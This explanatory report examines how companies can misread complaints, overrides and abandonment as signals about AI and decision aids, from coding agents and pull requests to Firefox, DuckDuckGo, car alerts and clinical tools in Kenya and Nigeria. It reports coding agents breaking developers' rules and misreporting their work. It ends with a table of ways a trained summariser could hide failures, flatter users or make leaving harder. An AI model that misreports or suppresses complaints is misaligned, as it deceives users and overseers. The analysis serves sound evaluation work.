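Tang and colleagues also found that the number of failure episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The shares of episodes involving broken rules and misreporting rose, while the shares involving faulty code, misdiagnosis and doing too much fell. The researchers suggest that training may reward code that passes its tests, while following a developer's rules and reporting honestly are harder to measure and so improve less.

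A problem can account for a rising share of episodes even as it becomes less common. Suppose 1,000 messages used to produce 100 episodes, 30 of which involved broken rules, and now produce 50, 20 of which do. The share has risen from 30% to 40%, although agents break rules a third less often.

The mix of sessions also changed over the period. Early sessions were mostly in a code editor, while later ones were increasingly in a command-line window, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs. The command-line sessions had about 5 episodes per 100 messages and the editor sessions about 13, so the overall rate would have fallen somewhat even if agents had stayed the same. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the share of broken rules still rose clearly in both. The share of misreporting also rose in both, but not by enough to rule out chance in either. The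 trend is therefore better evidence that rule-following has lagged behind coding skill than that honesty has.

### Rejection without comment

Tang and colleagues don't count cases where a developer silently undoes an agent's work or edits the code by hand. They acknowledge that this affects some failures more than others, since people are more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a small bug they can fix themselves. Suppose agents break 40 rules and write 40 bugs, and developers complain about 90% of the broken rules but only 40% of the bugs. The log would contain 36 complaints about rules and 16 about bugs, which is close to the ratio between broken rules and faulty code in the table above, even though both failures are equally common in this example.

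Pull requests give some idea of how common silent rejection might be. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or close, and agents now submit many of them. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that 68% of a sample of rejected requests had no clear explanation from a reviewer. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 rejected requests and found that no person had meaningfully engaged with 38% of them. But *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) looked at 326 proposed bug fixes and found that maintainers had closed only 4% without explanation and another 5% without any review. The rate of silent rejection evidently depends on the projects and on how researchers classify it.

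These silent rejections aren't all judgements on the agent's work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributed 36% of 353 rejections to failures by the agent and 31% to ordinary project business, such as duplicate requests or changes someone else had already made. It could not classify the other 33%, often because the maintainer had closed the request without comment. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* also lists a lack of confidence in AI among the reasons for rejection that appear for agents' requests but not for people's.

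Counting all the code that users discard without comment as evidence of misalignment would include many cases where the agent did nothing wrong, but excluding it would overrepresent the failures that users complain about. Coding records partly solve this problem because an analyst can check whether the discarded code broke a rule or failed a test.

### Interruptions rise with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new users do, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. If interruptions measured only how badly an agent behaves, people who had learned to use it well should interrupt it less. Over a similar range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let Claude Code run without approving each action rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

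Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every action can reject a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who disliked Claude Code had probably left long before their 750th session, so the later figures describe those who found it worth keeping.

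A company that tracks only its total interruption rate can easily misread it. If beginners interrupt 5% of turns, experienced users interrupt 9%, and each group accounts for half of all turns, the total rate is 7%. If new users then raise the beginners' share to three quarters, the rate falls to 6%, and the agent seems to have improved even though it hasn't changed. Such a shift is plausible, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. To use interruptions as evidence about the agent, an analyst would at least have to compare users with similar experience and the same approval settings.

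Users also interrupt for mixed reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. About a fifth of interruptions therefore involved no complaint, and those from users who had enough help are the coding equivalent of good abandonment.

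Developers are more critical of the agent when they explain their own interventions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's, because the survey counts people who ever intervene for a given reason, while Anthropic counts individual interruptions. People may also remember the annoying interruptions better.

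Interventions can still fall when an agent improves. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff presumably gained experience during those months, which should have increased interruptions, so the fall probably reflects a better agent or product.

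Whether users give up also depends on their skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, novices ended up with a failed task and no code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An agent popular with beginners will therefore look worse on abandonment than one that only experts use. The study also interpreted corrections in two different ways. Claude rated users as more expert partly according to whether they corrected it, but the study also treated pushback as a sign that the session had gone wrong.

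### Simulating the user's objections

Because pushback depends so much on the user and the task, the cleanest comparison would give the same person the same task with a different agent. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) try to simulate this in *SWE-WhatIf*. An AI model reads a recorded session and lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish and what prompted the user to raise it. A simulated user then works through the task with a new agent and objects to the agent's actions only when the real user's behaviour gives grounds to. For example, if Sam's new agent doesn't change the tests, the simulated Sam has no reason to mention them.

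Kim and colleagues tested the method on 89 recorded sessions. At each point where the real user had replied, the simulator wrote its own reply, and an AI judge compared the two. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average similarity was 53.2 for a single reply and 44.9 for three in a row, both the best results among the simulators they tried. But the simulator's list of wishes came from the whole session, including the replies it was trying to reproduce, so this isn't prediction in the usual sense. Predicting a user's objections in an unrecorded session would be harder.

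In a second test, they replayed each session with two agents. One had instructions to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other had instructions to avoid them. Kim and colleagues scored each replay by

score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

where the messages are those sent after the opening request. The agent that avoided the disliked actions won on 52 tasks, lost on 23 and tied on 14, a win rate of 66.3% if a tie counts as half a win. The simulated users could therefore tell the two agents apart more often than chance, but they missed the difference in more than a third of the tasks.

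The formula treats fewer messages as better, which isn't always true. If the real user sent 5 messages, an agent that meets every goal after 5 messages scores 100, while one that meets only 60% of the goals after one message scores 180. The simulator makes this less likely because it normally keeps asking until the agent has met every goal or stopped making progress, but real users give up sooner. When 16 people reviewed simulations of themselves, they marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them and 38% as partly like them. Three said the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go.

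The replays also suggest that pushback depends on how well the agent suits the user. Kim and colleagues ran five AI models on 58 of the tasks. GPT-6 Sol ranked first when the opening request was detailed, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first when it was brief. A company could therefore see complaints fall because its users had learned to write more detailed requests.

Simulated users don't raise objections that the real user never made. Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted whatever they didn't object to, and their simulated users ignore anything the recording gives no evidence about. If Sam had never mentioned the tests and hadn't noticed that the agent rewrote one, the simulated Sam would accept the same kind of rewrite from every new agent.

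## Switched-off features, departures and opinion polls

A coding agent's log shows what a user asked for, what the agent did and what the user threw away. Companies often know much less about people who reject their AI features. They may have only a count of accounts that turned a feature off, a rise in a rival's downloads, or an opinion poll.

### Firefox's switch for blocking AI

In late 2025 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced plans for more AI, and many users objected. In February 2026 it added a switch to the desktop settings that blocks all of the browser's newer AI features. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* explains that users can also block features one at a time, including page translation, link previews and the sidebar chatbot.

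By June about 1% of users had blocked all of Firefox's AI features and another 3% had blocked some, according to The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), gave the same figures in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* and wrote that "almost nobody used it". Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, so 1% could mean two million people.

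The other 96% may be content with the AI features, or they may have other reasons for not blocking them. Many may not know that the switch exists, since Mozilla was still promoting it in September. Others may know about it but never change their settings. Some may not bother because a chatbot that stays closed in a sidebar is easy to ignore. Mozilla's settings also separate features that are "available" from those that a user has "enabled", so a person who hasn't blocked a feature may never have used it.

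These explanations imply very different levels of dislike:

share who block = share who want the features gone × share of those who know about the switch × share of those who then use it

If everyone who wanted the features gone knew about the switch and used it, 1% of users wanted them gone. If only a fifth of them knew about it, and a quarter of that fifth used it, 20% of users wanted the features gone. The switch arrived on desktop computers, so if the 1% is a share of all users and half of them are on phones, 2% of the people who had the switch used it. Mozilla could test for ignorance by showing the switch to a random sample of users when they open the browser. If hardly any of them used it, ignorance couldn't explain much of the 96%.

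Enzor-DeMeo said that most people found value in features such as translation, while features closer to generative AI, which writes or draws something new, were more likely to be switched off. Users block both kinds in the same menu with the same few clicks, so not knowing about the menu or being generally reluctant to change settings doesn't easily explain the difference. The difference suggests that users who open the menu object to particular features more than to AI as such, although a more visible feature would also attract more attention.

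He also warns against concluding that people love AI. He cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, yet 59% weren't confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

### DuckDuckGo's vote

A month before Firefox got its switch, the search engine DuckDuckGo held a public vote on AI. In *Yes AI or No AI, that is the question*, its founder, Weinberg, invited people to vote on an open website and launched two versions of the search engine, one with its AI features turned up and one with them off. In the final tally, 90% of the 175,354 votes were against AI, according to *DuckDuckGo's Public Vote Shows 90% Opposition to AI Integration in Search* (2026).

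Part of the gap between 90% in DuckDuckGo's vote and 1% at Firefox exists because Firefox users who do nothing count as having kept the AI features, while people who ignore DuckDuckGo's vote aren't counted.

The people who bother to vote may differ greatly from those who don't, which is called self-selection. DuckDuckGo attracts people who care about privacy, and the company announced the vote on Reddit, where people who feel strongly could pass it on. The odds in the result are the odds in the population multiplied by how much likelier opponents are to vote than supporters. This gives the difference in turnout that would produce a 90% vote against AI:

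| True share against AI | How many times likelier opponents must be to vote |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 25% | 27 |
| 10% | 81 |

A ratio of 9 seems plausible for a vote like this, so the result is compatible with an evenly divided public. A ratio of 81 would be more surprising, so opposition probably wasn't tiny among the people the vote reached. A random sample as large as this vote would have a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points, but that margin measures only chance error. Another million votes from the same sort of people wouldn't remove the bias in who voted.

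The share of votes against AI also fell as more people voted. Cyber Daily reported 93% against after 61,487 votes, but the final figure was 90%. About 88% of later voters must therefore have been against AI, so early voters were apparently more likely to oppose it.

The two options, "Yes AI" and "No AI", also did not distinguish between people who reject AI altogether and people who dislike having it imposed on them. DuckDuckGo's communications chief said in PC Gamer's *DuckDuckGo's AI-free search saw nearly 28% more visits* (2026) that the company's own AI answers remain popular.

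### A surge from a small base

Downloads and visits at least show what people did. On 19 May 2026, Google announced that it was adding more AI to its search engine. Over six days the following week, DuckDuckGo's US app installs averaged 18.1% higher than a week earlier, and visits to its "No AI" page were up 22.7%, according to Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs*. The Thai news site Sanook (2026), citing MacRumors, reported that visits to that page had more than tripled by 28 May. These are DuckDuckGo's own figures, but PPC Land reports that Apptopia, an independent analytics firm, estimated a 29% rise in daily US downloads.

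*DuckDuckGo Usage Surges Since Google I/O 26* (2026) reported that growth in the US was several times the international rate, and DuckDuckGo argued from this that Google's announcement caused the rise. The comparison makes a worldwide cause less likely, but it doesn't rule out other American causes, such as news coverage of DuckDuckGo itself or the Memorial Day weekend, when installs peaked. Google's announcement is still the most likely explanation.

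The rise is much weaker evidence of how many people left Google. DuckDuckGo handles about 2% of American searches and Google about 85%. If DuckDuckGo's share had also grown by 18%, to about 2.4%, entirely at Google's expense, Google would have lost only about 0.4% of its searches. Even this probably overstates the loss, because an 18% rise in installs doesn't mean 18% more users. If 100,000 people normally install the app in a week, the rise adds 18,000, some of whom will keep using Google as well.

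Few people left, but those who stayed weren't necessarily happy. Google offers no setting that turns off its AI Overviews, so people who dislike them have to click through to a plain page of links, install a browser extension or leave. Some people in the experiments with forced AI Mode also used an extension to avoid it. A Firefox user with the same complaint can block the feature and keep using the browser. The same dislike would therefore show up as switched-off features in Firefox and as workarounds or departures at Google, so comparing only switch-off rates or user numbers would be misleading.

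### What drivers leave switched on

Cars provide a better-designed comparison, because several makers offer the same function with different alerts and controls. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, has repeatedly checked which driver-assistance systems people leave on. In its latest such survey, reported in Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, observers recorded the settings of 2,384 cars that customers had brought in for service at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. The observers checked only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so the setting usually reflected either the driver's choice or the factory default.

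Lane systems warn drivers who drift out of their lane, and most can also steer the car back. They were switched on in 87% of the cars, but the rate varied widely by maker.

| Maker | Main type of lane alert | Lane system on |
|---|---|---|
| Mazda | Driver chooses vibration or sound | 99% |
| Volvo | Vibration | 93% |
| Ford | Vibration | 78% |
| Honda | Vibration, then sound | 75% |
| Hyundai | Sound | 63% |
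| Kia (only 41 cars) | Sound | 56% |

The two makers that relied on sound had the lowest rates of use, which suggests that the type of alert mattered and that drivers didn't simply object to help with staying in their lane. A lane alert can also go off when a driver changes lanes on purpose without signalling, so drivers may hear it often when nothing is wrong.

The makers' cars and customers differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive on its own. But Cox and colleagues also cite an earlier field test in which some drivers could choose how the car warned them. Those drivers preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by 9 to 1, and lane warnings were on twice as much in their cars as in another model that could only beep.

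Speed warnings show a similar pattern within a single brand. Ninety percent of Volvos displayed a visual warning when the driver exceeded the speed limit. Of the Volvos that could also sound an alert, only 15% had the sound on. Most of these drivers apparently accepted the visual warning but not the audible one.

Factory settings complicate this. Cox and colleagues didn't know all of them, and Volvo drivers may have left the sound off because it came that way. The manual for one Mazda model gives the default as a speed-limit display with no warning. Among Mazda cars, 77% had that setting and only 22% had the visual warning on. Honda turned the warning on at the factory in at least three of five models, and 78% of its cars had it on. The defaults may explain much of this difference, which strengthens the case that they also reduced use of Firefox's switch.

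Whether a feature is on also depends on how easy the setting is to change. After adjusting for maker and other differences, Cox and colleagues found that lane systems were 15% more likely to be on if drivers had to go through a menu to change the setting than if they could press a button. Some Mazdas have both, with a button that turns the system off until the next restart. An observer who checks the menu of such a car will find the system on even if the driver presses the button on every trip.

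Some drivers do disagree with the system's goal. In another IIHS survey that the paper cites, 80% of drivers said they would accept an audible alert at 10 miles an hour over the limit, but only 30% at one or two over. A driver who turns off an alert that sounds at one mile an hour over may want help avoiding dangerous speeds without wanting to obey the limit exactly. Changing the alert's threshold would help show whether drivers dislike the noise or disagree with the goal.

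The share of cars with their lane system on rose from 51% in the previous survey, in 2016, to 87% in the new one, but Mazda and Volvo, the makers with the highest rates, supplied 60% of the cars in the new survey. Giving all six makers equal weight would lower the new figure to about 77%. Use still rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo individually, so the mix of brands doesn't explain the whole increase. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox said that the new designs were "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Both changes raise the share of systems left on, but only making them less annoying helps drivers.

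Drivers' own reports can give a very different impression. *New IAG study* (Hines, 2026) reports that 60% of Australian drivers turn such systems off, based on research by the insurer IAG that included a survey of 2,024 drivers. But 57% use the systems regularly, so some drivers must do both. Someone who turns off lane assistance on a narrow road and turns it back on later counts in both groups, though an IIHS observer would probably find the system on. Crash data in the same research linked every system studied to fewer crashes of the kind it was meant to prevent, so many drivers are switching off systems that work.

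The makers of Dana's meeting summariser could use this method by showing some users the summaries in a pop-up window and giving others an unobtrusive calendar link to the same summaries. If only the pop-up group switched the feature off, the summaries themselves probably weren't the problem. If both groups switched it off equally often, the makers would have more reason to compare the summaries with the transcripts.

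### When giving up counts as success

Some companies count a departure in the assistant's favour. Containment rate, a common measure for customer-service chatbots, is the share of contacts that never reach a person:

containment rate = contacts that end without a transfer to a person / all eligible contacts

Wonderchat, which sells customer-service chatbots, gives an example in which 560 of 800 conversations end without a transfer to a human, a containment rate of 70%. It acknowledges that a customer who gives up can count as contained, just like one who gets the right answer. Fini, another seller, says that companies often count silent abandonment as containment by default.

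Suppose the chatbot solved the problem in 400 of those 560 conversations, and the other 160 customers gave up. The company then makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and 80 more people give up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solved the problem | 400 | 400 |
| Customer gave up | 160 | 240 |
| Customer reached a person | 240 | 160 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |

The chatbot solves no more problems than before, but its containment rate rises by ten points. Hong and colleagues studied a general assistant and found that most conversations in which users complained ended right after another bad answer. In customer support, each of those conversations would count as contained, as long as the customer never reached a person.

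The saving may not last either. In a survey by the research firm Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but a customer who gives up on a chatbot may well phone later, and the company then pays for a call it had counted as avoided.

A company can catch some of these cases by checking whether the same customer gets in touch again within a few days. It can also check the outcome of some requests directly. For example, if a customer asked the chatbot to cancel an order, the order system shows whether the chatbot cancelled it.

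## Ignored advice checked against the right answer

Researchers can also check whether users were right to override some decision aids, such as tools that score risks or warn about prescriptions. They compare each override, a decision that went against the tool's recommendation, with what happened later or with an expert's judgement.

### Wrong risk scores on a child-welfare hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. It uses public records to predict whether the authorities will later remove a child from the home and whether somebody will report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

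For a time the tool displayed some wrong scores, because faulty database queries returned zeros for some of its inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) treated this fault as a natural experiment, since it changed one thing much as an experimenter might have. They recalculated the correct score for each report and examined the cases where it differed from the displayed score.

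Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. This seems to have been good judgement, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families whose reports the workers set aside, so we don't know how many of those decisions were mistakes.

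A single override was still weak evidence of a wrong score. Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all mandatory labels, so an override was only a little more than 1.26 times as likely when the label was wrong as when it was right. If one label in ten was wrong, an override would raise the chance of a wrong label from 10% to about 13%.

The workers could also see the correct records behind the score and had learned to do the job without the tool, advantages that other users may lack. The glitch probably most affected the scores of families with long records, which a worker might have noticed anyway. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so disagreeing with it isn't necessarily a mistake.

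The glitch was a fault in the data and didn't change the model's objective. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that predicted risk is only one factor in deciding whether to investigate. A worker may reject a correctly calculated score because the agency has just visited the family, or because of what the caller said. Those overrides come closer to showing misalignment, since they reflect a gap between what the tool predicts and what the agency wants to decide.

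### Overridden medication alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, and doctors dismiss many of these warnings. Two studies led by Karen Nanji assessed whether the dismissals were appropriate. The first covered more than 157,000 alerts to outpatient clinicians in the Boston area, who overrode 52% of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports that 53% of those overrides were clinically appropriate. In the second, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Becker's Hospital Review reports that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

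These averages hide large differences between types of alert. In the hospital study, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate when the alert concerned a patient's kidneys, and 26.4% when it concerned the patient's age. A hospital that responded to the 60% figure by showing fewer alerts of every kind would also remove warnings that doctors had been wrong to ignore.

Alert fatigue is one reason doctors ignore good warnings. After seeing many useless alerts, they stop reading them closely and miss the ones that matter. Suppose a doctor gets 50 alerts a day, of which 5 are important, and she dismisses 40 without reading them. On average, she will dismiss 36 useless alerts and 4 important ones. A reviewer would find that 90% of her dismissals were appropriate, although she used no judgement and missed most of the important alerts.

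A high share of appropriate overrides can therefore mean that doctors are good at spotting bad alerts, or only that most alerts are bad. To tell these apart, reviewers also have to judge the alerts that doctors followed.

Software sometimes counts a response as an override when it is closer to agreement. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Some may have picked whichever reason was quickest. But if the reasons they gave were true, most of these overrides came from doctors who accepted the advice and went ahead with the prescription.

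### Estimating how many overrides were right

Reviewing every override is usually too expensive, so researchers review a random sample. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 overrides, reviews 100 of them and finds that 40 were correct. The best estimate is that 400 of the 1,000 were correct. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true number is probably between 310 and 490.

This check works only if the sample is random. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) found that 68.2% of 496 overrides were appropriate, but those overrides came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the figure may not apply to their colleagues.

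Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 20% of correct overrides and 20% of incorrect ones, the same correction that applies to a complaint classifier gives a true share of (0.40 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 33%.

The estimate leaves out the advice that users followed, so it doesn't show how good the system is. Suppose users also followed 1,000 recommendations, and 10% of those were wrong. In that case, they overrode 400 of the 500 wrong recommendations (80%) and 600 of the 1,500 right ones (40%), so an override has a likelihood ratio of 2. If 40% of the followed recommendations were wrong too, the ratio would be 1, and overrides wouldn't help identify bad advice.

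Even a correct override usually shows only that the advice was inaccurate. Suppose that in 35 of the 40 correct overrides, the software lacked a fact the doctor knew, such as that the patient had taken the same two drugs together for years without harm. In the other 5, it recommended a cheaper drug that would have suited the patient less well. Better records would fix only the first 35, because a better-informed system that aimed to save money would still recommend the cheaper drug. The sample would then suggest that about 50 of the 1,000 overrides reflect a conflict over objectives, though with only 5 cases the true number could be anywhere from under 20 to over 110.

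Real alerts may contain such conflicts. The trade publication HealthExec reports that outpatient clinicians overrode 85% of alerts that suggested replacing a drug with one from an approved list, the highest rate for any type of alert. Insurers and hospitals often draw up these lists partly to control costs. Some clinicians presumably rejected the suggestion because they put the patient's needs first, but others may have had no objection to saving money and rejected it because they knew the substitute wouldn't work.

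### Barcodes attached to carts

Many hospitals require nurses to scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine so that software can check that they match. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* reports that a 2008 study by Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Staff attached patients' barcodes to computer carts, for instance, or carried several patients' pre-scanned medicines on one cart.

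Many of the causes are faults in the equipment or in how it fits the work. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of research in hospitals, lists drugs and wristbands without working barcodes, unreliable networks and inflexible software. In *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), researchers watched nurses leave the computer in the corridor and memorise the patient's details before walking to the bed. Like the system's designers, these nurses wanted the right patient to get the right drug.

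The workarounds also create new ways to make the error the system exists to prevent. If a nurse scans a barcode on the cart, the software checks the drug against the name on that barcode, even if a different patient is in the bed, and the log records a completed safety check. A hospital that measured success by the share of doses scanned would count this as perfect compliance, and would have to send someone to the ward to discover the workaround.

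### Warnings left in red in Kenya

Language models can now comment on a whole consultation, which gives clinicians more advice to follow or ignore. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in Nairobi, where Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow box on her screen showed advice to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

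The box came from AI Consult, a tool the clinic chain Penda Health built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the notes as the clinician writes them and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to open, or red for a serious problem. A clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. It ran the tool silently for the rest, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen. Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on at least one part of the consultation was still red.

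At first this rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference. Penda then sped up the software, which had often responded too late to be useful. Managers coached clinicians and told each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the others.

Avoidance therefore halved without Penda changing models. Penda adjusted the model's instructions early in the rollout, but any general drop in red warnings would have shown up in the silent version too. Slow software, old habits and a lack of encouragement must have caused much of the early avoidance. The rate doesn't show how much each contributed. As Korom and colleagues note, a warning left in red could mean that the clinician hadn't seen it, hadn't read it or had decided against it.

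Following more of the warnings seems to have helped. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. During the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was 4%, which could have been due to chance.

But clinicians also had a new reason to write notes that would satisfy the software, and their notes got longer. When AI models graded the same kind of notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors was about 20%. Korom and colleagues suggest that this larger figure may be a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Patients reported no clear difference. After eight days, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

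The physicians' ratings also show how often an unresolved warning went with a real error:

| Last response | Diagnosis wrong | Treatment wrong | Tests wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Red warnings were associated with worse care for diagnosis and treatment. But in more than half the visits where the diagnosis stayed red, the clinician had made no serious diagnostic error, and the colours were uninformative about the choice of tests. The physicians' ratings are also not very reliable, because agreement between two physicians on whether the same visit contained an error was low (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

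The study also recorded avoidance by patients. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine went to another clinic or pharmacy less often (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they expected. A clinic that tried to keep patients from going elsewhere might therefore prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics.

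### Ignored warnings in later trials

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Unlike the earlier rollout, it added no incentives to follow the advice. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

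A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice, so a count of ignored warnings would miss most of the decisions that the panel disagreed with.

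Clinicians may also be poor at recognising harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers, reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier tool used in Kenya in 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) ended up in the final notes. The two percentages measure different things, but they provide no evidence that clinicians ignored harmful advice more often than other advice.

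Whether advice counts as good also depends on the standard used. The tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines in all but 14 of the 1,469 encounters, so it agreed with them in at least 101 of the 115 encounters where it gave harmful advice. An analyst who judged advice by those guidelines would have marked a clinician wrong for rejecting the harmful part.

### When the experts disagree

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers with less training than a doctor saw 660 patients at two clinics in Nigeria, drafted a care plan for each and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined each patient independently and provided the actual treatment, which gave the study a better standard for judging the model's advice. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each of the model's recommendations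 would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's.

| Effect of following the recommendation | Number per patient | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 37% |
| Further from it | 1.32 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 19% |

Health workers ignored 63% of the recommendations that would have improved the plan by this measure and 66% of those that would have made it worse. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so the fact that a health worker ignored a recommendation was almost no evidence of its quality. The call workers in Allegheny County did better, perhaps because they could check the records behind the score and had experience making the same decisions.

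The health workers' own reports were no more informative. They said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters and reported an error in only 0.5%. In a survey at the end, 10 of 18 said it sometimes made errors. The form required them to explain any error they reported, which probably discouraged reporting.

Abaluck and colleagues also asked senior academic physicians to review the records of 59 patients, chosen mostly because the on-site physician had seen a serious problem or a large change in the plan. These reviewers found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a difference of only 4 points, which could have been due to chance.

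Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's comments changed the health workers' plans for these patients, and the academic physicians rated those changes more highly than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians may have known more about the long-term risks. But the on-site physicians may have thought that the treatment wouldn't work for that patient, or that blood pressure had little to do with why the patient had come. In the last case, the two groups would be disagreeing about what the visit was for, and only one would think a health worker was right to ignore the model's advice.

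## Training experiments in which models learn to prevent complaints

In the clinics, researchers could compare ignored advice with a physician's own opinion, but a company that trains an assistant on its users' reactions often has only those reactions to judge by. If complaints fall after training, the assistant may be serving users better, or it may have become better at keeping them from complaining.

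A complaint reaches the company only if somebody is dissatisfied and shows it, so roughly

complaint rate = share of users who are dissatisfied × share of those who show it

If 30% of users are dissatisfied and 40% of them complain, the complaint rate is 12%. Suppose that after training, 35% are dissatisfied but only 20% of them complain. The complaint rate falls to 7%, even though more users are unhappy. If 20% of dissatisfied users continued to complain, dissatisfaction would have to reach 60% before the complaint rate returned to 12%. This is an example of signal suppression, a fall in recorded complaints or departures that isn't caused by a fall in dissatisfaction.

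"Dissatisfied" here has to include people who would object if they knew what the assistant had done. A user whose assistant never booked his hotel may be satisfied until he arrives and finds he has no reservation.

Halving either factor halves the complaint rate, so training that rewards a low rate doesn't favour better service over users who complain less. The meeting summariser that drops conditions could make users less likely to complain in at least five ways.

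| Route | What the summariser might do |
|---|---|
| Hide the failure | Stop linking each line to the transcript, so that fewer people check it |
| Flatter the user | Add that Dana ran the meeting superbly |
| Steer the user away from the request | Suggest that a complicated meeting doesn't need a summary |
| Make leaving harder | Warn Dana about losing her old summaries whenever she asks how to switch it off |
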